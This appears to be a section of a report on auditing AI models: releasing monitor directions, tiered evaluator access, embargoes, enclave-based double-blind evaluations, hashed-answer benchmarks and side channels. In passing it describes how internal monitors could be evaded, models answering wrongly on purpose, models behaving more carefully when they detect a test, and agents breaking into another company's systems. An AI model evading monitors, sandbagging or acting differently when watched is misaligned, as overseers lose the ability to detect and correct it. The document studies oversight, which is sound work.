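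A direction is harder to protect because the auditor and the attacker need the same information from it. Suppose a probe separates cheating from honest work with an error rate of 7%, and the auditor adds random noise to the direction before publishing it. The table assumes that both kinds of work are equally common and that the activations follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

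| Length of the noise, compared with the direction | Match with the true direction (1 is perfect) | Probe's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 7% |
| Equal | 0.71 | 15% |
| Three times as long | 0.32 | 32% |

With the most noise, the probe is wrong almost a third of the time, which makes it nearly useless to an auditor. The noisy direction still points partly the right way, so it may still help someone who wants to change the model's behaviour and can try different strengths. Publishing the direction again with fresh noise would let anyone remove some of the noise by averaging the versions.

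Coarsening the direction by rounding its numbers has the same weakness, because rounding heavy enough to prevent misuse also makes the direction useless to legitimate users. The auditor's practical options are therefore to release something other than the artefact, delay its release, or let people use it without giving them a copy.

### Releasing part of a finding

The auditor can publish the finding in words and withhold the numbers. That may be enough for a customer, who mainly needs to know whether the agent cheats and whether the developer can detect it, but other researchers can't check the result. A description may also reveal more than it seems to, because the second half of the tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turns descriptions back into approximate activations. Anyone with a version trained for the same model could try this on raw descriptions in an audit report. A short summary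 in the auditor's own words would be much harder to reverse.

Results on an agreed test give readers firmer evidence of how well a probe detects cheating. The auditor chooses the cases, runs the developer's probe on them and publishes how often it misses cheating and how often it raises a false alarm. Readers also need to know how common cheating is. If it occurs in 100 of 100,000 tasks, a probe that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest work will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real. An attacker can learn from these figures that the probe misses 10% of cheating, but not which cases it misses.

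Delaying release suits artefacts that go out of date. Separately trained models arrange their internals differently, so a direction found in a retired model is usually of little use against its replacement. The auditor could publish the full finding once the developer has withdrawn the model or changed the monitor. A delay doesn't work for open-weight models, because people can keep using copies after the developer withdraws them. It also keeps other researchers from checking the monitor while it is in use, when checks matter most.

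With remote analysis, the auditor sends programs to the model and gets back results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can do everything they list for full white-box access, including interpretability and retraining, except copy the weights. The developer still has to control what the interface returns. An auditor could in principle use raw gradients to rebuild parts of the model, so the interface might return only a probe's scores and a summary. Running the analysis in a secure enclave, hardware that hides a computation even from the machine's operator, could further protect both the developer and the auditor.

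Developers may not need to give auditors access to every layer. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect whether four large language models were lying, and gave the probes access to more and more layers, starting from the output. The first hidden layer was crucial, and further layers added little. With unfamiliar kinds of lies, more access sometimes made the results worse. The early layers, far from the output, helped most in a different task, which was to catch developers who pass off the response to one query as the response to another. That experiment used small classifiers, so it only hints at what auditors of large models would need.

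### The debate over open publication

Much interpretability research is public. The website Neuronpedia (2026) announced in November that it had 8.6 million neurons (single units inside a model) from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. They released the code, the trained tools and a demonstration on an open-weight model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did much the same.

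Supporters of openness can point out that outsiders find mistakes. The failure of honesty steering in AuditBench was found by testing it against other tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues released their models so that others could do the same. If only developers can test their monitors, regulators have to take their word that the monitors work. Secrecy may also do little to prevent misuse, because attackers who can only send prompts cannot apply a direction, and those who have a model's weights can look for directions themselves using published methods.

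The main argument for withholding findings is that a ready-made artefact saves an attacker the skill and time needed to find it, and nobody can recall it after release. Oksuz and colleagues similarly argue that once a developer releases a whole explanation tool, limits on queries no longer help, so the developer has to check for leaks beforehand. Better knowledge of how models work could also help developers build more capable ones. Finally, a model might learn about a monitor from its training data, but it would have to control its own activations to evade the monitor, and it is unclear how well models can do that.

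The case for publishing is stronger for a general method than for the details of a monitor in use. Publishing a method lets many people test and improve it, and an attacker still has to apply it to a particular model. Publishing the exact direction and threshold of a working monitor teaches other researchers less and is most useful to someone trying to evade it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes a similar distinction. The distinction is harder to maintain for open-weight models, because anyone with a good method and the public weights may be able to recreate the monitor.

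The question has become more pressing because developers have begun to rely on these tools. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools that turn a model's internal activity into text are the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but Lindsey expects this to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

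As long as internal monitors are a second line of defence, other defences may still stop an attacker who gets past one. If developers come to depend on these monitors, a leaked threshold will do more damage, but so will a faulty monitor that no outsider has tested.

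## Giving different audiences different access

A developer can let a few outsiders test a working monitor without publishing its threshold. Statistical agencies share confidential records in a similar way, with stricter conditions for more detailed records. This is usually called tiered access.

### How statistical agencies do it

Many agencies offer three kinds of access:

- **Public tables and files:** anyone can download them, so the agency has to make the data themselves safe by coarsening them or adding noise.
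- **Licensed files:** researchers sign a contract and keep a more detailed file on their own institution's computers. The agency removes names and the most identifying details, and relies on the contract for the rest.
- **Research data centres:** researchers work on confidential records in a facility that the agency controls, or over a secure connection to it. They can't copy the records, and staff check every result before it leaves.

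Researchers need an approved project and a background check to use one of the US Census Bureau's centres, and they swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can lead to up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

Staff check results by applying the methods of disclosure control to one request at a time. If a researcher wanted to take out the average income of dentists in a town that has only two, staff would refuse, because either dentist could work out the other's income. They would probably approve an estimate of how much an extra year of schooling adds to wages if it were based on 50,000 workers, because it would reveal almost nothing about any one of them.

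In the early 2000s, statisticians at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes, a checklist for such decisions. The last column of the table shows how it might apply to an AI audit. This is an analogy, but Charnock and colleagues recommend most of the measures listed there.

| | Question | In a research data centre | In an AI audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A panel approves the proposal | Auditor and developer agree the scope in writing |
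| Safe people | Will the users keep to the rules? | Background check, training, oath | Screening and a confidentiality agreement |
| Safe settings | Does the place of access prevent misuse? | Locked-down computers | On-site rooms, accounts that expire, logs of who opened what |
| Safe data | What could the records themselves reveal? | Staff remove names | Auditors see only what their task needs |
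| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | Staff check each table | Someone removes details an attacker could use |

An agency can relax one safeguard if it is strict about others. It knows nothing about the people who download a public table, so the table has to be safe for anyone to use. In a research centre, the records stay nearly intact, and the agency relies instead on controlling who uses them, where they use them and what results they can take out.

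That last check is the hardest to carry over to AI. A census office has little reason to hide a researcher's findings about wages. In an AI audit, the developer usually knows best which details are dangerous, but it also has a stake in how the findings look.

Settings are easier to adapt to AI audits. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear sites in person. They also describe a remote method in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, use them to write tests, and then submit the tests to be run on the real model and data.

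Someone still has to decide which results can be released. Casper and colleagues think that releasing a small subset of a model's weights would probably do little harm, but that products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. They therefore suggest a process for developers to object to particular requests and for resolving those disputes.

### Three levels of access for AI evaluators

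The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues try to define it. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and combine the three into access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Black-box access, including the model's written reasoning and a version trained without refusals | Also word probabilities, responses of the safety filters, and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Also all activations and gradients, and direct access to the filters |
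| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, statements about internal tests, how the safety filters work and perform | Also detailed methods of the internal tests, and settings for tools and sampling | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
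| Matching term in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the results |

The match with the Code's terms is their interpretation, and they say the Code allows others. Following best practice does not necessarily satisfy the Code.

In practice, access has fallen short of even the lowest level. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues thought in January that developers could already offer AL2, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

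Deeper access can partly make up for lack of time. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question it should always answer "no". An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one "yes". An evaluator who also sees the word probabilities can read that chance from a single query.

However, one resource can't always replace another. An evaluator with black-box access may miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) even after reading the full dataset. An evaluator with only a few days can't make use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

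The levels rank how much an evaluator can learn, not how much harm a leak could do. A version of the model without refusals belongs to AL1, but someone planning a cyberattack might prefer it to most of what AL3 adds. A developer that based its security on the levels would protect that version too lightly, so it would do better to choose safeguards for each item separately.

### Researchers and governments

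The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, though not from AI developers. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the outcome, can keep the data secure and need it to study risks to society. They must also publish their results free of charge.

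A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. Under this system, a public body chooses the researchers, whereas in AI evaluations the developer has mostly chosen who gets access.

Governments also have to decide what to share with each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should pass on to an international network of similar bodies. She suggests asking whether each kind of information includes a company's secrets, and whether it could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If none of these applies, she recommends that the institutes share it by default. If any does, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still tell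 a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards for evaluations | Detailed evaluation methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Forecasts of what AI will be able to do | Reports on cyber incidents at AI companies |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results, once the model is out | Test results, before the model is out |

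Test results become easier to share after a model is released, when a leak would do less commercial damage. Evaluation methods are hard to share safely because an evaluator has to draw out a dangerous ability in order to measure it, and a leaked method would help others draw it out too. Even a forecast could do harm if it gave a criminal a reason to steal a particular model.

Thurnherr warns that sharing could also lead institutes to all adopt the same methods and so make the same mistakes, even if nothing leaks. Her categories are broad, and she expects them to need splitting. For instance, evaluation results for chemistry might need different treatment from results for flattery.

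*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view among experts at a workshop on AI risk. They wanted to share general findings widely and keep detailed attack scenarios for trusted technical bodies. How much each recipient saw would depend on its security clearance and legal mandate. The experts also thought that the structure of a risk estimate, such as the steps an attack requires, would often be more useful to others than the exact probabilities, and less sensitive.

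In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, about as long as the 20 working days in AL1. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the order disclaims any licensing requirement but works like one in practice. The framework gives more information to the government but not to the public.

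### What deeper access buys

Developers resist giving auditors access and auditors ask for more, often without evidence of what more access would add. Goyal and colleagues tested this in three simulated audits. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied access to the model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represented computing power. The earlier auditing game on hidden objectives had compared teams that differed in several ways at once.

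To measure fairness, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Deeper access reduced the error in this estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. When the probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10.

The gap between the groups depends only on the model's outputs. If an auditor simply counts decisions for 50 people from each group, and about half of each group get a "yes", the typical error in the gap is 10 percentage points. With 5,000 people from each group, it falls to 1 point. Seeing the model's internals doesn't tell the auditor much more about people who aren't in the sample.

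In the manipulation test, the probe had to detect when a developer passed off the response to one query as the response to another. Goyal and colleagues scored it by how often it rated a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

With access to only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score behind the prediction raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. With full access, the probe averaged about 0.69, which is well short of reliable, though that average includes probes with very few queries. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the score only slightly.

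**Lies.** The third audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to tell lies from honest replies, with the same kind of score:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored slightly higher than one given 3,000 transcripts without the hidden layer. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and for Mistral more transcripts could replace the hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give too little access for Mistral.

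The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues had trained them on cases where models were instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on others. When models lied by changing their answer under pressure, the score for two of the models fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes worse at recognising new kinds of lies, perhaps because they fit the details of the old ones too closely.

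A real auditor would also rarely have thousands of replies with reliable labels. The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so their results provide little evidence about large models. Better methods might learn more from the same access, so the results are best read as a minimum.

Developers and auditors might negotiate the number of queries and which layers of a model to open, as well as the general type of access. For a fairness audit, an auditor might accept black-box access in return for many more queries. For lie detection, the developer might open one layer and keep the rest closed.

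The developer might not have to share all of that layer. Goyal and colleagues kept their probes small by averaging the activations over each reply and compressing them to 256 numbers. A developer could do this step itself and return only those numbers, which would hide the model's width and most of the detail. Nobody has tested how well this protects a model, but the lie-detection scores in the table came from data compressed this way.

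### Leaks and what auditors remember

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that holds a finding has a 2% chance of leaking it, and they leak independently, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

with ten organisations and about 45% with thirty. (The 2% is invented.) Limits on what each recipient sees don't reduce the number of leaks, but they reduce the damage from most of them.

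Locked-down computers can stop people from copying files, but auditors still leave with whatever they remember. This matters little for census data, because a researcher who remembers one household's record can't do much with it. But an auditor who remembers that a certain training method worked, or that an expensive one failed, may have learned something a rival would pay for. Confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce for this kind of knowledge, because auditors may use it without noticing.

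Casper and colleagues think developers exaggerate the problem. AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other, so employees may take more of this knowledge to rivals than auditors do. Companies accept that risk with employees because they need staff, but they have less reason to accept it with auditors, who may also find something embarrassing.

Casper and colleagues suggest adopting measures from financial auditing, where auditors are trained in confidentiality, sign contracts with specific restrictions and face legal limits on conflicts of interest. They are less sure that auditors working in a developer's offices would respond to the same incentives as its employees, unless those incentives had legal backing.

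### A small pool of auditors

Few people pass strict vetting, and many of those who do depend on developers for access. Thurnherr notes that a government institute without legal powers also depends on developers for access. If it upsets a company by sharing too much, the company can stop cooperating, and the institute may not know what to ask for.

Outside investigators' access can be very narrow. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

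Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants wanted to stop organisations from auditing developers they had previously advised. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a topic for research. Random assignment would prevent developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but it needs a larger pool of people with both the skills and the clearance.

Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Their experiments partly support using both. Outside auditors with enough queries can check fairness well, while embedded evaluators could focus on deception and manipulation.

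### When an embargo breaks

Different audiences can also get access at different times. Under an embargo, the people who have to fix a flaw learn about it first, and everyone else learns about it on an agreed date. An auditor who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models would need a similar arrangement.

In October 2026, an embargo failed on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. An attacker could use one of them to run commands on a server without logging in. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, and news reports give these dates:

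- **27 August:** the PHP team opened a confidential advisory on the flaw.
- **25 September:** developers proposed a fix, which eventually changed 390 files.
- **17 October:** Amazon recorded an attempted attack, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
- **20 October:** screenshots of an attack tool and a short video of it appeared online. A security company, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.
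- **21 October:** PHP released the fixes a day earlier than planned. Mass attack activity began soon afterwards, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports.

The leak gave defenders an accurate picture of how serious the flaws were but the wrong advice about what to do. Daubois found that the most repeated advice was to switch off a setting that mattered only for the other, less discussed flaw. The confidential advisory listed removing PHP's memory limit as the first stopgap, but none of the write-ups he read mentioned it. People were unlikely to guess it, because removing a limit sounds unsafe.

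*PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation blamed Chainguard, a software company, for shipping fixes early. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up and that the decision was wrong.

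Who is right depends on whether attackers already knew about the vulnerability. If they did, waiting only left users exposed, but if they didn't, an early fix helped them find it while most websites were still unprotected. Amazon's record from 17 October suggests that somebody knew before the public leak, but one attempt doesn't show how many others did.

Secrecy had also reduced the pressure on the people responsible for the fix. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation said it had found one of the flaws in 2024 and then stalled for months. A fixed end date gives a developer a reason to hurry that an open-ended embargo may not.

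An auditor who shares a jailbreak under embargo should therefore expect it to leak early. The auditor could prepare a short public notice with the correct temporary measures and publish it as soon as the jailbreak leaks. The notice would help companies that run their own services more than it would help people who use downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### Restricting a finding about cryptography

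In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing unreleased models. The two companies gave different audiences different amounts of information:

| Audience | What it got |
| --- | --- |
| US government | A prompt report of the weaknesses, and a say in what to disclose and when |
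| The public | That the weaknesses exist and pose no immediate threat, which standards they don't affect, and advice to switch to those standards |
| Other researchers | No methods and no exact dates of discovery |

The unaffected standards are the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. People who run websites or banks can act on this advice without knowing how an attack would work. The companies also restricted access to the findings and said they would add safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

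Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk, and other cryptographers could check and build on the work. The weaknesses in the December statement, however, are in cryptography that people rely on now.

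Withholding the details caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the government tried to calm fears. Outsiders can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat, so they have to rely on two companies and a government that all have reasons to avoid a panic.

The companies' reassurance that the post-quantum standards were unaffected also told attackers that the weaknesses are in older cryptography. The companies also disclosed that two teams had found weaknesses separately, which showed that a skilled team with a capable model can succeed. Both facts make searching for the weaknesses more attractive, though defenders needed the first one to know which standards to move to.

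If two companies could find such weaknesses within months, others probably can too. The restrictions may therefore only delay misuse, and the companies seem to be planning for that. They had expected to switch their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, starting with the most critical ones.

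## Testing without showing the model or the test

A company that shares a secret with vetted outsiders relies on them to keep it. Cryptographers have looked for ways to run a test without sharing the secret. An AI evaluation usually involves two secrets, the developer's model weights and the auditor's test. The auditor keeps the test secret because some questions are dangerous in themselves, and any question loses its value once a developer has trained a model on it.

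Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that an auditor who tests a model through its API sends the developer every prompt in readable form. They know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Developers can promise not to store the prompts, but even an honest developer may accidentally include some in later training data.

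Four methods protect one of the secrets or both:

| Method | What the auditor can't see | What the developer can't see | What people have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hashed answers | The model | The answers | The developer's report of its own score |
| Secure enclave | The model | The questions and answers | The chipmaker and the software in the enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model | Nothing | The mathematics of the proof |
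| Commitment | A document the developer will publish later | A document the auditor will publish later | That the author will publish it |

### Publishing questions with hashed answers

Publishing an exam on biological weapons with its answers is dangerous, because the two together would make a handbook. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes publishing the questions with a hash of each answer. A hash is the same kind of fingerprint that a developer can use to commit to its training data, and it is practically impossible to turn back into the text. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

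The method has five steps:

1. Several experts write questions and answers, and hash each answer together with its question.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which the hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.
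5. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches.

The auditor can tell that the experts agree without learning their answer. But any difference in an answer changes its hash, so each question needs a single unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The method therefore can't score a laboratory protocol or a piece of attack code.

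The main weakness of hashed answers is that they can be guessed. Anyone can find the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing both words. To make guessing expensive, Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function, set so that each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. If the answer is on a list of 10,000 common chemicals, trying them all would take about a week on one core, or ten minutes on 1,000 rented ones. At an assumed price of 3 cents per core-hour, the search would cost about $5.

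A language model can shorten the list. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question only 3% of the time. After 100 tries, the chance that it has given the right answer at least once is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

and the hash shows which try was right. An attacker can therefore get a reliable answer from an unreliable model in under two hours. Bricman replies that the knowledge was then already partly in the model, and that a hashmark only has to cost attackers more than other ways of finding the answer. This defence gets weaker as the models available to attackers improve, since they need fewer guesses.

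Bricman shows that developers who are told only how many of their answers are right can still identify correct answers through differencing. If a developer changes one answer and its score drops from 7 to 6, the old answer was correct.

An auditor also can't rely on a low score, which is the score a developer wants in a test for dangerous knowledge. A developer can prove that its model knows an answer by showing the answer, but it can hide that knowledge by reporting fewer matches than it found. The model might also give wrong answers on purpose, which Bricman says the method can't prevent.

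### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave lets the two sides run the test on the model in a machine that neither can look into. Each chip derives a key for signing messages from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it destroys at the end. When software loads, the chip calculates the software's hash and signs it, producing a statement called an attestation. Anyone who has inspected the software can calculate its hash themselves and send data only if the two hashes match.

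Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for AI evaluations:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring code.
2. The enclave starts, creates an encryption key, and attests to both the key and its own software.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. They then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can read them.
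4. The enclave runs the test and calculates a single overall result.
5. It publishes the result in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, while using ordinary processors instead of a GPU raised it about 22 times. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on the GPU, so the result partly reflects the compression.

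Newer GPUs can work as enclaves themselves, which removes most of the overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings and 30% to 40% with the standard ones. The GPU calculates at full speed in either case, and the delay comes mainly from encrypting data sent between it and other chips.

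Interpretability tools slow this traffic down further. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave of eight GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a tool from AISI that copies out a model's activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company supplied the platform.

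Generating a token takes hundreds of instructions from the main processor to the GPU. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. The tool can't read activations during a replay, so the software has to send every instruction separately across the encrypted link. For GLM-5.1 the enclave added 33% with the tool running. These are the times for a second model:

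| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording on, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Recording off, with tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The 38% figure comes from comparing two slow runs. The inspected run took nearly five times as long as ordinary use of the model outside an enclave (2.168/0.445 ≈ 4.9), mainly because the recording was off. That is tolerable for an audit with a few thousand prompts, but it would add a lot of computing time for a monitor that checks every customer's query. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could turn off the recording only for the layers the auditor wants to see.

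### The first double-blind evaluation

An attestation helps only if people know what the software does. The developer's code for running its model and the auditor's code for scoring the answers may each be a trade secret. But if nobody outside the developer has read the code that runs the model, the auditor can't be sure that it won't copy the test questions to the developer.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code down into small operations. Multiplying two tables of numbers isn't a secret, even if the order in which a model does its multiplications is. Their procedure for what they call a double-blind evaluation works like this:

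1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. If they need to, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
4. They upload the real model, the real test and their code, with any secret passages blacked out. A program checks that those passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
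5. Each side reviews the other's visible code. The enclave runs the test only if both approve, and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

In August 2026 Google announced the first use of this method on a company's own model. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with previously unused MLCommons prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The software came from OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that had tried the idea with Anthropic and AISI in 2024. That trial put nothing confidential at risk because it used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

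The 2026 pilot fell short of the design in three ways, which Trask and colleagues describe openly:

- Google would have needed too much work to rewrite its code with open-source operations only. Some of the code therefore stayed hidden and unchecked, which AVERI knew and accepted.
- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys.
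- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave is meant to protect a customer from the cloud provider, as long as the provider and the chipmaker don't work together. In this pilot, the cloud provider was also the company under test. Writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Given the three gaps, it would be more accurate to say that Google could have seen them only by making a deliberate effort and breaching the agreement. This is still better than sending the prompts through an API, where Google could see them by accident.

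Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot therefore showed that the method can work, but the public learned nothing about Gemini from it.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort, while computing power was a minor obstacle. They hope to replace much of that legal and review work with standard automated checks. The model was small enough for one GPU, but the largest models need many. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that when several GPUs share an enclave, the attestation omits part of the network between them, including the settings that determine where data go. An auditor of a larger model would have to trust that those settings were correct.

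### Side channels and broken chips

Someone who can't read a computation may still learn from how long it takes, how much power it uses or how much data it produces. These clues are called side channels. Suppose a model generates 200 tokens per second, refuses a harmful request in 20 tokens and needs 800 for an unsafe answer. A refusal then takes 0.1 seconds and an unsafe answer takes 4. If the operator of the machine could time each response, it could count the failures without reading a single prompt. The enclave could prevent this by making every response take equally long, but the test would then take as long as if the model had failed every time. (The numbers are invented.)

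Other attacks target the chip. Schnabl and colleagues mention one in which the attacker makes two memory addresses point to the same location, which can break the enclave's isolation from the rest of the machine. If the secret numbers in a chip leak, an attacker could use them to sign false attestations. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still adds significant protection when combined with other defences.

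The two sides could run the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that a false result would require all of them to be broken. But Schnabl and colleagues note that one broken chip would then be enough to leak the model or the questions. If each of three chips independently has a 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three are is

0.05³ ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 8,000, while the chance that at least one is broken rises to 14%. Using several chips makes more sense when the sides worry about faked scores than when they worry about stolen weights.

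### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

A developer could submit a careful model for testing and sell a different one. McCann-Sayles and Verma say an enclave lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if they have a trustworthy hash of the weights customers use.

Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by running the public service in an enclave too. Before answering anyone, the enclave compares the hash of its model with the one in the public log and stops if they differ. With each reply, the user gets a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. If the reply is harmful, the user can show a regulator which audited model produced it. The procedure Trask and colleagues describe for Gemini has no such step for customers.

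This check fails if even one weight changes, because the hash changes too. A developer that updates its model weekly would need a new audit each time, unless the auditor had agreed beforehand which changes don't matter. Compression raises the same problem. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike.

A deployed model may also behave differently from the tested one even if their weights match. Developers add filters, standing instructions and tools around a model, so the attestation has to cover these too. And a model that detects a test may behave more carefully during it than with customers, even though its hash is the same.

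### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a chip's secrets. The developer can use one to show that a particular model earned a particular score:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. The auditor supplies the questions and the scoring rule.
3. The developer runs the test and writes the whole calculation as a long list of equations.
4. It turns the equations into a proof that weights with the published hash produced the stated score. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.
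5. Anyone can check the proof, usually much faster than they could repeat the test.

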